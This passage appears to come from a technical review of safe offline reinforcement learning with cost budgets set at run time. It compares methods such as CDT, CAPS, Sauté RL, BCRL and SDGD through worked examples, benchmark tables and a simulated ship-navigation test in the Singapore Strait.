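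If the environment has no randomness, $\epsilon$ is zero, and the total cost stays within the budget whenever that is possible. Expected and actual cost are then the same, so the guarantee holds for every episode. But it still depends on a perfect cost estimate, which a neural network trained on recorded data won't provide.

With randomness, the extra term can be very large. In a 1,000-step episode, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 allows an extra cost of 100. The actual expected cost can also far exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and a bold action incurs no cost 99% of the time but otherwise leads to an unavoidable cost of 500. Its expected cost is 5, so it passes the test. If nothing goes wrong, the cost so far is still zero and the same action passes again. After 100 such steps, the chance of at least one accident is 63%, and the expected cost is about 317. The test doesn't account for repeated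 risks because $Q^c$ assumes that the cautious policy takes over after each bold action.

### Tests inside and outside the training range

Liu and colleagues varied CDT's target cost while keeping its target reward fixed. They compared CDT with a version of behaviour cloning (copying recorded actions) that also takes the budget as an input. Within the range of recorded costs, CDT's average cost rose and fell with the target and stayed below it. Behaviour cloning also adapted to some extent.

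When the budget was above the highest cost in the data, behaviour cloning's cost rose sharply on a task with a simulated car, and its reward fell significantly on the other tasks. CDT's cost and reward levelled off instead.

This result is useful, but a budget above every recorded cost is easier to meet than one below every recorded cost. A policy can meet the higher budget by continuing to do what it did at the highest recorded cost. Meeting the lower one requires safer behaviour than any episode in the data, and the reported test beyond the data did not include such a budget.

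CCPO was trained on budgets of 20, 40 and 60, then tested on budgets from 10 to 70 in steps of 5, over 50 episodes for each of five training runs. Six of the new budgets were inside the training range and four (10, 15, 65 and 70) were outside it. The table gives the average amount by which cost exceeded the budget across all ten new budgets. The simple method appends the budget to the state and trains with a standard Lagrangian algorithm. The blending method trains a separate policy for each budget and mixes the actions of the nearest two.

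| Task | CCPO | Simple method (SAC) | Blending (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car, circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone, circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone, run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Ant, run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

CCPO did much better on four tasks, but blending was safer on the last one. When blending was trained with six budgets instead of three, its average excess across four tasks was still 12.49, compared with CCPO's 0.69, but this comparison left out the ant task.

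These averages combine budgets inside and outside the training range, which only the paper's charts separate. On the ant task, an average excess of 3.25 over ten budgets could mean 3.25 at each one. It could also mean no excess at eight of them and about 16 at each of the two smallest, more than doubling the allowed cost. (On three tasks, the published averages for all budgets and for new budgets are also inconsistent with an equal weighting of the 13 budgets, so the exact calculation is unclear.)

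Chemingui and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, the 38 in DSRL. They trained CAPS and CDT once for each task, then changed only the budget. The table shows how many tasks each method completed with an average cost within the limit. In each pair of budgets, the larger applies to Safety-Gymnasium tasks and the smaller to the others. The two versions of CAPS use different offline learning algorithms, IQL and SAC+BC.

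| Budgets | CAPS (IQL) | CAPS (SAC+BC) | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

All three did worst at the smallest budgets, where CAPS (IQL) exceeded the average limit on more than half the tasks. Chemingui and colleagues call this reasonable because the benchmark was designed for larger budgets. That explains the result but doesn't make the policies safer for a user who needs a budget of 5. The totals also don't separate tasks where the data include episodes within such a small budget from tasks where they don't.

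CDT's results look much worse in Chemingui and colleagues' main comparison than in the original paper by Liu and colleagues, mostly because the tasks differ. On the five tasks that Liu and colleagues used, CDT's average normalised cost in the comparison was between 0.63 and 1.02. On four Safety-Gymnasium tasks where a robot presses buttons, it was between 2.71 and 3.53. The layout of the button tasks changes every episode, so luck may play a larger part in the best recordings.

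### A request that nothing enforces

The main objection to conditioning is that the budget is only an input to the network. If the network has learned to respond to it badly, or hardly at all, nothing prevents the next action from exceeding the budget. On the car-running task, for example, the plain Decision Transformer with a cost target incurred a cost almost 12 times the budget it was given.

Part of the trouble is that CDT treats the budget as a target to match, while a user means it as an upper limit. CDT's ordinary training labels record what each episode cost, so a target of 30 means "behave like an episode that cost 30", whereas a user who sets a budget of 30 would be happy with 10. B2R (Boundary-to-Region, NeurIPS 2025) addresses this by treating reward as a target and cost as a boundary. It relabels recorded episodes that stayed within a chosen budget so that they all start with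 the same cost allowance, regardless of the cost they went on to incur. The network can then learn that using less than the full allowance is acceptable. Because the relabelling happens before training, it cannot block an unsafe action during deployment.

The cost discounting described earlier can also make an over-budget policy look safe. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) trains a model to reconstruct the undiscounted total cost from discounted values, and also gives the budget to the policy. It reports higher rewards than other methods on DSRL while meeting the constraint at different budgets. Putting the cost and the budget on the same scale removes one systematic error, but the reconstructed cost is still an estimate.

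CAPS goes further by checking each action against the budget before taking it. But it still has to choose one of its policies' actions when none passes, and a cost estimate that is too low will let an unsafe action through. An engineer who uses it would need to test the cost estimates at the smallest budget users may request, where there is the least room for error.

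## Ship navigation in the Singapore Strait: acting on the remaining budget

A policy that receives only its original budget can't become more careful as that budget runs down. One remedy is to give it the remaining budget at every step and penalise it heavily for running out. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) does this for systems that learn online. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) works offline instead, and tests budget-conditioned reachability (BCRL) on recorded ship traffic in the Singapore Strait. BCRL estimates the future cost of each action and trains a policy only on actions whose estimated cost fits within the remaining budget.

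### Sauté RL: a penalty for running out

"Sauté" is short for "safety augmented". The method adds the remaining budget $z$ to the state. It starts at $b$ and becomes $(z - c)/\gamma$ after a cost of $c$, the rule that TREBI also uses. The reward then depends on whether any budget is left:

$$\tilde{r} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } z \ge 0, \\ -n & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

The modified task has no constraint, so a developer can train almost any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it.

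If $n$ is infinite, even a tiny chance of exceeding the budget makes the expected reward infinitely bad. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy for this task avoids an infinite penalty, it stays within the budget with probability one. They assume that costs are never negative and that some policy can always stay within the budget. The result applies only to the best policy, which training may not find.

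In practice $n$ must be finite, so a policy may accept a small risk of exceeding the budget. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the reward but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the budget, and $n$, the penalty at every step after the overspend, is 200. With ten such steps left, the expected penalty is $0.001 \times 10 \times 200 = 2$, so the policy avoids the shortcut. With one step left, the expected penalty is 0.2, so the policy takes it. The finite penalty is therefore weakest near the end of an episode. Raising $n$ helps only up to a point. On a simulated double pendulum, values of 10,000 and above produced more episodes with unusually high costs than a value of 100, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in training.

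Most of the Sauté RL experiments tested each policy on 100 episodes. On a simpler pendulum task, the Sauté versions of three algorithms stayed within the budget in every episode, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO sometimes went over. In Safety Gym, the Sauté policies went over budget in a few episodes and earned so little reward in a few others that their average dropped. The Lagrangian method and CPO earned more on average but regularly went over budget.

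Another test removed the remaining budget from the state and kept the penalty. On the double pendulum, the policy became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and earned less reward. McMahan and Zhu's Proposition 1 predicts this loss for a policy that can't observe its past costs. On the simpler pendulum, the change made little difference because every episode started from nearly the same position, so the policy could infer roughly how much budget it had used.

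A user can change the budget by changing the starting value of $z$. Policies trained at a budget of 60 and tested at 40 and 80 went over budget in some episodes. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the constraint better. Sauté RL still has to exceed budgets during training to learn about the penalty, and the Sauté RL paper does not cover tasks with more than one constraint.

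### The least achievable future cost

A ship's operator can't let a learning system cause near misses in a real strait, which is why Brahmanage and Kumar train on recorded data. BCRL first ignores reward and estimates the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve from each state:

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Bigr].$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the system must take action $a$ first. With a remaining budget of $\delta$, the allowed actions are those the budget can cover:

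$$A(s,\delta) = \{a : Q^*(s,a) \le \delta\}.$$

After each step the remaining budget becomes $(\delta - c)/\gamma$. Here is the car from the first section again, with a budget of 10 and no discounting:

| Road | Cost now | Least cost afterwards | $Q^*$ | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the hill | 4 | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| Into the valley | 2 | 9 | 11 | No |

The valley road uses less of the budget at first, but it would leave the car with 8 when it needs at least 9 to get out. The hill road leaves 6, and the car needs 5.

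If nothing is random and $V^*$ is exact, a designer needs only this rule. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a policy limited to allowed actions always has an allowed next action and never exceeds the budget. They also prove it doesn't exclude any deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint, so the designer gives up no reward by using the rule.

$V^*$ depends on the costs and the environment, but not on the reward or the policy BCRL trains. Unlike a Lagrangian method, BCRL can therefore learn the costs separately, then use an ordinary offline algorithm to maximise reward among the allowed actions.

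It does this by pairing each recorded action with a random budget $\delta$, drawn between $Q^*(s,a)$ and the largest possible budget, so the action appears in training only with budgets that could cover it. An action with a $Q^*$ of 9 may appear with a budget of 10 or 50, but never with a budget of 5. Every recorded step can be used, because every action fits within some budget.

### Why exact tracking fails under chance

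Suppose 5 units of budget remain and an action costs nothing now. Half the time it leads to a state with no further cost, and half the time to a state where the least achievable cost is 10. Its expected future cost is

$$Q^* = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5,$$

so the action passes the test. The action itself was free, so exact tracking still shows 5 afterwards. After the bad outcome every action needs at least 10, and none is allowed.

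The policy can't even meet an average limit this way. After the good outcome, it has 5 units left and may use them all to earn reward. After the bad outcome, it must use at least 10. If it does both, the average is at least 7.5, which exceeds the 5 that remained.

Averaging over outcomes does avoid one of TREBI's problems. TREBI's plans assigned zero cost to the earlier gamble, which has a one-in-ten chance of a breakdown with a cost of 50. A correct $Q^*$ gives the gamble an expected cost of 5. That is still within a budget of 10, so the gamble is allowed, and one episode in ten has a cost of 50.

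### A budget that rises after bad luck

For random environments, Brahmanage and Kumar replace the exact update with one they call soft budget-tracking:

$$\delta' = V^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The new budget is the least cost achievable from the state the system has reached, plus any budget that was spare before the action. In the example nothing was spare, so the budget becomes 0 after the good outcome and 10 after the bad one. The policy always has an allowed action, and the average cost stays at 5. But half the episodes cost 10, twice what the user had left.

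The soft update also reduces the remaining budget when a risky action causes no accident. The earlier action on which CAPS failed had a 1% chance of an unavoidable cost of 500, with a budget of 10. CAPS could keep repeating it, but soft tracking deducts its expected cost of 5 after each use without an accident, so the policy can use it only twice before switching to a free alternative. The expected cost is then 9.95, but about 2% of episodes still have an accident and incur the full cost of 500.

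The starting budget also depends on which starting state the voyage happens to get. It equals the user's budget plus $V^*$ at that state, minus the average $V^*$ over all starting states. Suppose $V^*$, the least achievable cost, is 8 for voyages that begin in heavy traffic and 2 for the rest. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is 5. With a user budget of 6, a voyage that begins in heavy traffic then starts with a budget of 9, and a quiet one starts with 3.

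Brahmanage and Kumar assume that $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are exact and that the user's budget is at least the average $V^*$ at the start. Under these assumptions, they prove that a policy that takes only allowed actions under this update never runs out of them. They also prove that its expected discounted future cost from any point is at most the current $\delta$, and that its expected discounted cost over all starting states is at most the user's budget. The cost bounds apply only to expected cost and do not limit the probability or size of an overspend in a single episode.

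The rule can still be stricter than an ordinary expected-cost constraint, because it never allows an action that is certain to exceed the remaining budget. But it does allow actions that have a low average cost and are occasionally disastrous.

A per-episode guarantee would need a $V^*$ based on the worst possible outcome instead of the average. The 0-or-10 action would then count as 10 and fail the test, and exact tracking would work, as it does in McMahan and Zhu's method. But the worst outcome of an action may never appear in the recorded data, and a policy that allowed for every conceivable accident might be too cautious to let the ship sail.

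### Two budgets at once

Brahmanage and Kumar say their method extends naturally to several kinds of cost, by allowing only the actions that pass the test for each budget. But the method then no longer guarantees that an allowed action exists. Suppose a ship has a budget of 5 units of fuel and 5 units of delay. Going fast uses 10 units of fuel and causes no delay, while going slowly uses no fuel and causes 10 units of delay. The lowest achievable fuel use and the lowest achievable delay are both zero, so the starting state passes both tests, but neither action does. Each minimum comes from a different policy, and the ship can follow only one. This is consistent with McMahan and Zhu's proof that even finding a safe policy is hard with two budgets.

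### How the working system uses the budget

The tested software does not use soft tracking at run time. It takes the actual remaining budget, $b$ minus the cost $C$ so far, spreads it evenly over the remaining steps, and converts the result into a discounted total:

$$\delta = \frac{b - C}{H - t} \cdot \frac{1 - \gamma^{H-t}}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With a budget of 20 over 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy starts with $\delta = 2$. If it has used 18 of that budget by the halfway point, $\delta$ drops to 0.4.

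This converts the user's undiscounted budget to the discounted scale used in training. It also tracks real costs, as a user who cares about each episode would want. But the expected-cost theorem doesn't cover this rule. The rule deducts nothing when a risk leads to no cost, so the problem of repeated risks can return. It also assumes that costs arrive evenly. If a ship immediately faces ten unavoidable unsafe steps, their discounted cost is about 9.6, far above a $\delta$ of 2, even though their real cost of 10 is only half the budget.

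The software also doesn't check each action before taking it. BCRL used the set of allowed actions to prepare the training data, and Brahmanage and Kumar found that they needed no further penalty to keep the policy close to it. At run time, the policy receives the state and $\delta$ and returns an action, and nothing blocks an action that would exceed the remaining budget, as is also the case with CDT.

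### Results on DSRL

Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on all 38 DSRL tasks under the benchmark's usual protocol. They compared it with CDT, CAPS, CCAC and LSPC, a method that first learns a cautious policy and then searches near it for one that earns more reward. Each cell in the last three columns gives average normalised reward, then average normalised cost.

| Method | Tasks within the average limit | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
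|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 38 | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| CAPS | 34 | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CCAC | 22 | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| CDT | 21 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| LSPC | 20 | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |

BCRL is the only method that stays within the limit on every task. Its reward is close to CAPS's on the robot tasks and much higher on the driving tasks. It trains in 7 to 18 minutes per task on one graphics card, while some other methods take two to three hours.

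These are averages, and the published spreads show that individual episodes went over the budget. On one button-pressing task, BCRL's normalised cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10. Numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation that large, so some of the costs must have been above the budget. The same reasoning applies to at least 16 of the 38 tasks.

The version trained with exact tracking also kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks, including those that Brahmanage and Kumar describe as random. Exact tracking can fail when outcomes are random, but this seems to matter little on these benchmarks. Both versions use the same run-time rule, which may narrow the difference between them.

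The ranking depends partly on whether a simulator may be used to choose which version of a policy to report. LSPC's developers tested their policy every 20,000 training steps and reported the best version. When Brahmanage and Kumar allowed this, LSPC stayed within the average limit on 37 tasks instead of 20. Their main comparison uses the final policy, which is fairer for offline learning because an operator with only recorded data can't test 50 versions and keep the safest.

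### When the estimate of $V^*$ is wrong

All of BCRL's guarantees assume an exact $V^*$, but in practice a neural network estimates it from data. If the estimate is too low, actions that would exceed the budget enter the training data as allowed ones. If it is too high, BCRL excludes good actions, and low budgets may fall outside the range it trains on. Even with an exact estimate, BCRL can't meet a budget below the lowest achievable cost.

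Brahmanage and Kumar tested the effect of a poor estimate by stopping the cost network's training early. They describe the effect as minor, which is fair for some of their six tasks but not for the two in which a car drives in a circle.

| Task | Normalised cost after 20% of cost training | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle 1 | 2.79 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.50 |
| Car, circle 2 | 2.49 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
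| Car, goal 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), speed limit | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

On the circle tasks, a half-trained estimate produced policies over the limit, and more training did not always help.

The estimate also depends on a setting called the expectile. At 0.5 it describes the average recorded action, and lower values move it towards the lowest-cost actions in the data. Raising the setting from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the normalised cost from 0.07 to 3.09 on a task with a rolling ball but reduced it from 1.19 to 0.80 on the hopper, so neither raising nor lowering it is safe for every task. Brahmanage and Kumar chose one setting for each of the three benchmark suites by experiment, and the result of 38 out of 38 depends on those choices. A shipping company would have to choose a setting without being able to test it at sea.

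Soft tracking would add another source of error if a system used it at run time. Without discounting, the update is the same as

$$\delta' = \delta - c + \bigl[c + V^*(s') - Q^*(s,a)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets averages zero when the estimates are exact, but may not when they are learned. An average error of 0.01 per step would overstate the budget by 10 units after 1,000 steps. Recalculating $\delta$ from the costs actually incurred, as the software does, prevents this drift.

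### Steering through recorded traffic

Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL by having its policy steer a simulated ship. They call this a real-world navigation task, but only the data came from the real world. The simulator is ShipNaviSim, which Pham, Brahmanage and Kumar (2025) propose for recommending routes in busy waters and for testing navigation systems.

The data come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position, speed and heading. Two years of records from a crowded part of the strait gave about 125,000 tracks of tankers and cargo ships. Most of the ships are 200 to 300 metres long. Each track gives a ship's position every ten seconds, typically for 100 to 150 steps, or about 17 to 25 minutes. The simulator uses 80% of the tracks for training and the rest for evaluation.

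In each episode, one simulated ship starts from a recorded position and must come within 200 metres of its goal. The policy observes the last five steps of movement by the ship and its ten nearest neighbours, then chooses the ship's change in position and heading. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100. Each step that ends within 555 metres of another ship incurs a cost of 1. Mariners consider this a close-quarters situation, though not necessarily a near collision.

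The table gives results from the most congested fifth of the scenarios, with three training seeds and 100 episodes each. The first row is for the recorded captains.

| | Steps in close quarters | Reached the goal | Average distance from recorded track | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m | 4.4 m/s |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m | 3.7 m/s |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m | 5.7 m/s |
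| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m | 8.5 m/s |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m | 21.4 m/s |

BCRL has the best balance among the learned policies. CCAC spent the least time near other ships but never reached the goal, and its average speed of 77 km/h isn't credible for a large tanker. The simulator allows this speed, which suggests that it puts few physical limits on how a ship moves.

The improvement over the captains is less certain. BCRL's close-quarters rate was four percentage points lower than theirs, but the reported spread was three points and there were only three training runs. BCRL also failed to reach the goal in 12% of episodes, which the captains by definition never did.

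More importantly, the other ships followed their recorded tracks and did not react. Real captains would give way or change speed when a neighbour behaved differently. Some of the recorded ships were responding to the ship the policy replaced, so they may turn to avoid a vessel that is no longer there. This could make the simulated strait more or less dangerous than the real one.

The experiment also provides little evidence about budgets set at run time, because none of the reported measures compares the cost of an episode with a budget or shows whether the ship became more cautious when its budget was smaller. A captain might want fewer close encounters at night or when carrying dangerous cargo. Researchers could test whether a policy adjusts to such limits by running one trained policy at several budgets in the same simulator and counting the violations.

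*JaxNaviSim* (2026), a later and larger simulator from the same university, covers eight busy regions of the strait with about 141 million AIS records from more than 30,000 vessels. It again lets learned models steer ships through recorded traffic. It reports collision rates, which measure danger more directly than time spent within 555 metres. Its safety baseline refines the actions a learned model proposes and cuts those rates to between 1% and 3% in simulation.

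## Budgets that change during an episode

The methods described so far subtract costs from the remaining budget as they occur, but assume that the user won't change the original budget during the episode. Lin and colleagues tested TREBI at 100 randomly chosen budgets as well as their five standard ones, but each budget applied to a whole episode. Real users may change their budgets partway through, as many of Shopee's advertisers do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce SDGD, a planner for such cases, in *Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and test it with a limit that changes twice during an episode. Both changes are increases, which are much easier to obey than cuts.

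### Cost estimates for half-finished plans

SDGD is a diffusion planner like TREBI, which uses cost estimates to steer each plan while removing its noise. Chen and colleagues object that these estimates are unreliable because a half-finished plan is still too noisy. On several DSRL tasks, they found that the correlation between estimated and true cost was low and unstable.

Suppose 10 units of budget remain. If a plan that will end up costing 14 has an estimate of 8, TREBI pushes it towards even more reward. If a plan that will cost 6 has an estimate of 12, TREBI pushes hard to lower its cost and gives up reward unnecessarily. A better cost network would only partly reduce these errors, because heavy noise hides most of the information it needs. TREBI can catch some of them when it chooses among several finished plans, but not if none of the plans fits the budget.

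### Giving the budget to the plan generator

SDGD aims for the same ideal distribution of plans as TREBI, but produces plans from it in a different way. The network that removes the noise takes the limit $l$ as an input. It learns what recorded trajectories with a cost of at most $l$ look like, and also what recorded trajectories look like in general. Write $s(l)$ for the correction it makes to a noisy plan when it has the limit, and $s(\varnothing)$ for the correction without one. SDGD uses

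$$s_{\text{safe}} = s(l) + w\,\bigl[s(l) - s(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

This technique, classifier-free guidance, amplifies the limit's effect. For example, suppose the network would raise a robot's planned speed by 2 without a limit and by 1 with a limit of 10. With $w = 2$, the correction is $1 + 2(1 - 2) = -1$, so SDGD lowers the speed.

SDGD then nudges the plan towards higher estimated reward. The reward estimate also comes from a noisy plan, so it may be as unreliable as TREBI's cost estimate, but an error in it is more likely to reduce reward than to make the plan exceed the budget.

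Chen and colleagues tested this arrangement by reversing it, so that the network took the reward as an input and a cost estimate steered the plan. The reversed version exceeded the limit on all five tasks. On a task with a running drone, its cost was 9.38 times the limit, compared with 0.58 times for SDGD. This is good evidence for their criticism, and more direct than a comparison between SDGD and TREBI, which would also reflect other differences between the systems.

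SDGD still has TREBI's problem with luck, because the ideal distribution leaves out the gambles that failed and went over budget.

### Relabelling plans that incur cost immediately

In many tasks, the behaviour that earns the most reward also incurs the highest cost, so guiding a plan towards higher reward can take it over its limit. When preparing the data for training its reward estimate, SDGD therefore subtracts a large fixed amount from a recorded trajectory's reward label if the trajectory incurs any cost in its first $f$ steps, the ones a planner would carry out before replanning. Later costs don't affect the label, because the system may still be able to avoid them when it replans.

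The penalty is large enough to put every trajectory with an early cost below every trajectory without one. If rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, plans have 32 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty must exceed

$$\frac{(1 - 0)(1 - 0.99^{32})}{1 - 0.99} \approx 27.5.$$

Suppose two trajectories are labelled with a penalty of 28. The first has a reward of 20 and incurs a cost of 1 immediately, so its label is −8. The second has a reward of 15 and incurs a cost of 3 near the end, so its label stays at 15. SDGD's reward estimate is higher for the second, even though its total cost is also higher.

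That preference makes sense if the later cost is avoidable. If it isn't, the system has only postponed it, and may have driven into the valley, which it can't leave without exceeding its budget. The penalty also doesn't depend on the remaining budget, so it discourages an immediate cost of 1 just as strongly when a user has 40 units left as when they have 1.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, relabelling reduces the cost that reward guidance adds to a plan. One condition is that moving away from early costs also lowers the total cost. The result compares SDGD with the same planner without relabelling, so it doesn't show that a plan stays within its limit. If relabelling lowers a plan's cost from 30 to 25, the theorem holds, but the plan still exceeds a limit of 10.

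Reward guidance can also push a plan over the budget. On the driving tasks, with $w = 1$, raising the strength of the reward guidance through four settings increased the normalised cost from 0.14 to 0.39, 0.78 and 1.84. A $w$ of 8 kept the cost at 0.21 even at the strongest setting, but reward fell from 0.51 to 0.31. An engineer therefore has to balance $w$ against the strength of the reward guidance.

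### Thirty-eight tasks at a budget of 10

Chen and colleagues compared SDGD with seven other methods, using a budget of 10 on all 38 DSRL tasks. This is the smallest of the benchmark's usual budgets for two of its suites and half the smallest for Safety-Gymnasium. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* introduced one of the seven, FISOR, which maximises reward within the region where it predicts the agent can avoid unsafe states altogether.

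| Method | Tasks within the average limit | Average normalised cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDGD | 36 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| FISOR | 27 | 1.90 | 0.35 |
| CAPS | 21 | 1.66 | 0.35 |
| CCAC | 20 | 5.38 | 0.18 |
| CDT | 16 | 2.61 | 0.41 |
| TREBI | 15 | 1.94 | 0.28 |

(The individual results put TREBI within the limit on 14 tasks, not 15. They also give 17 for CPQ, one of the two methods left out of this table, where the published total is 14.)

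SDGD was much safer than the other methods. On 21 tasks it also had the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit, partly because so many others exceeded it. Its reward on the four button-pressing tasks was between −0.05 and 0.05, so the robots achieved very little there. On the two tasks where SDGD exceeded the budget, its average costs were 2.74 and 4.56 times the budget.

Each task's figure is an average over DSRL's usual three training runs of 20 episodes. On seven of the 36 successful tasks, SDGD's average cost was at least 90% of the budget, so some individual episodes very likely exceeded it.

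SDGD's developers ran the comparison themselves, but at least their score for CAPS is consistent with other evidence. They found that the main version of CAPS stayed within a budget of 10 on 21 tasks, and Chemingui and colleagues' own results imply a number between 18 and 28. The comparison leaves out BCRL, which kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks at the benchmark's larger budgets, so it isn't clear whether SDGD or BCRL is safer.

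FISOR's second place is weak evidence about budgets set at run time, because FISOR is designed to avoid unsafe states whatever the budget is. Chen and colleagues ran a better test of adaptation, using a single trained SDGD model at limits of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks. Its average cost stayed within each limit, and its reward rose with the limit.

### A limit that only rises

Chen and colleagues compared SDGD with TREBI and CCAC in a test where the cost limit rises from 1 to 3 and then to 10 during an episode. They report that SDGD kept its cost below the current limit and earned more reward as the limit rose.

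A system could pass the safety part of this test without adapting to the changing limits, because a cost that stays below 1 throughout is also below 3 and 10. Only the higher reward suggests that SDGD responded to the new limits.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) proves that a policy certain to keep its future cost within $k$ is also certain to keep it within any larger limit, because every outcome that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second. Raising the budget therefore never makes a safe policy unsafe, but lowering it can, and sometimes no other policy can meet the smaller budget.

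### When a cut is possible to obey

Suppose a robot has a budget of 10. It has already used 6 and needs at least 1 more to finish. The user then changes the budget.

| New budget | Can the robot obey it? | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Yes | Continue as planned, or use up to 9 more |
| 8 | Yes | Use up to 2 more |
| 7 | Yes | Take only the cheapest way to finish |
| 5 | No | Finish at 7, which is 2 over |

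In general, let $C$ be the cost so far and $V^*(s)$ the least achievable future cost from the current state. If nothing is random, the system can obey a new budget $b'$ exactly when

$$C + V^*(s) \le b'.$$

Brahmanage and Kumar use this condition, $V^*(s) \le b' - C$, for the remaining budget, and here it applies at the moment the budget changes. In a random environment, a guarantee for this episode again needs a worst-case $V^*$ instead of an average one.

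The left-hand side is the lowest budget the system could still meet. Without randomness, it can never fall. An action $a$ raises it by $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero if $a$ is on the lowest-cost route to the end and positive otherwise. Even an action with no immediate cost can raise it. If the robot above takes a zero-cost shortcut to a place where finishing adds at least 3 to its total cost, its lowest possible total rises from 7 to 9. The robot could have met a budget cut to 8 before taking the shortcut, but not afterward.

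A system that must be able to obey a later cut therefore has to prepare for it. If the user may reduce the budget from 10 to 7 at any time in the first half of the episode, the robot must keep its lowest possible total at 7 or below until the halfway point. It can use the other 3 units only after that, even if the cut never comes. None of the methods described so far does this, because each one plans as though the current budget were final.

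Budget cuts that are impossible to meet also make methods hard to compare. If a test cuts the budget to 5 when the robot can't finish below 7, every method fails, so the violation rate can't show which one responded best. A fair test would record the minimum final cost, $C + V^*(s)$, at each cut. It could then count violations only for cuts that were possible to meet and, for the others, measure how far the final cost was above that minimum. The cuts would also need to come at different times, because episodes of the same policy can differ greatly. In 40 test episodes per task, Tetteh and Fleming found that the worst navigation episodes built up cost over long stretches, so a cut that is easy to meet in most episodes may already be impossible in those.

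### One total or several separate limits?

A limit that changes from 1 to 3 to 10 during an episode could apply either to the total cost since the start of the episode or to each part of the episode separately. In the first case, a robot that reaches the limit each time incurs a cost of 1, then 2 more, then 7 more, for a total of 10. In the second, it incurs 1, then 3, then 10, for a total of 14.

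Chen and colleagues define the problem in the second way. Their constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}[C_k(\tau)] \le l_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $C_k$ is the discounted cost of a stretch of the episode that starts at step $k$ and has a length set in advance. It limits the average cost of each stretch and carries nothing over from earlier ones. The AliExpress advertisers' seven-day windows work in a similar way.

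If the cost limit is 10 for every stretch of 50 steps, a robot could meet it throughout a 1,000-step episode and still have a total cost of 200, because the episode contains 20 such stretches end to end.

Separate limits also make cuts easier to obey, because past costs no longer count. The robot that has already used 6 can still meet a limit of 5 for the next stretch if it can keep the cost of that stretch to 5 or less. In the extreme case, each step has its own limit, like a speed limit that changes along a road. Wachi and colleagues list per-step limits as a separate type of constraint.

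Unlike TREBI, SDGD as published also doesn't subtract the cost already incurred from the limit. With a limit of 10, it would give the generator the same number whether the robot had used 9 units or none. An engineer who needs to limit the total could supply the remaining budget, $l - C$, instead, since the generator accepts a different limit for each plan. But Chen and colleagues' mid-episode results don't show how well that would work, especially after the limit is cut, when $l - C$ may be very small or negative.

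### Tests in which the limit falls

Tests that cut a cumulative budget mid-episode seem to be rare. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) come close in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They train policies that adapt to an unfamiliar task over several episodes by using the record of earlier episodes, without changing the network. Some of the training data has what they call dynamic budgets, but each is drawn once and resets at the start of every episode. Within an episode, the remaining budget falls only when the system incurs a cost.

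Their method also penalizes predicted cost and adjusts the penalty's weight after each episode, raising it if the episode went over budget. This lowered the average cost in all five test environments, but it also lowered the reward in four of them. If a user cut the budget halfway through an episode, the weight would not change until the episode ended. The network also receives the remaining budget as an input, so it could respond sooner, but how well it responded would depend on its training.

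*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives language-model agents budgets for steps, text or calls to other software. Each observation includes the agent's starting and remaining budgets, and the remaining budget falls by exactly the cost of each action. In two of the test environments, declaring a task complete also uses budget. An agent that has used 6 units and needs 1 more to declare its task complete is in the same position as the robot above.

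A sudden budget cut may be harder for policies that take their own history as input, such as CDT and the networks of Kwon and colleagues. In their training data, the remaining budget never drops from 8 to 3 without recorded costs of 5. A policy whose only inputs are the state and the remaining budget doesn't have this problem, because its inputs are the same whether costs or a cut reduced the budget to 3. It can handle the cut if it has learned to act well in that state with 3 left.

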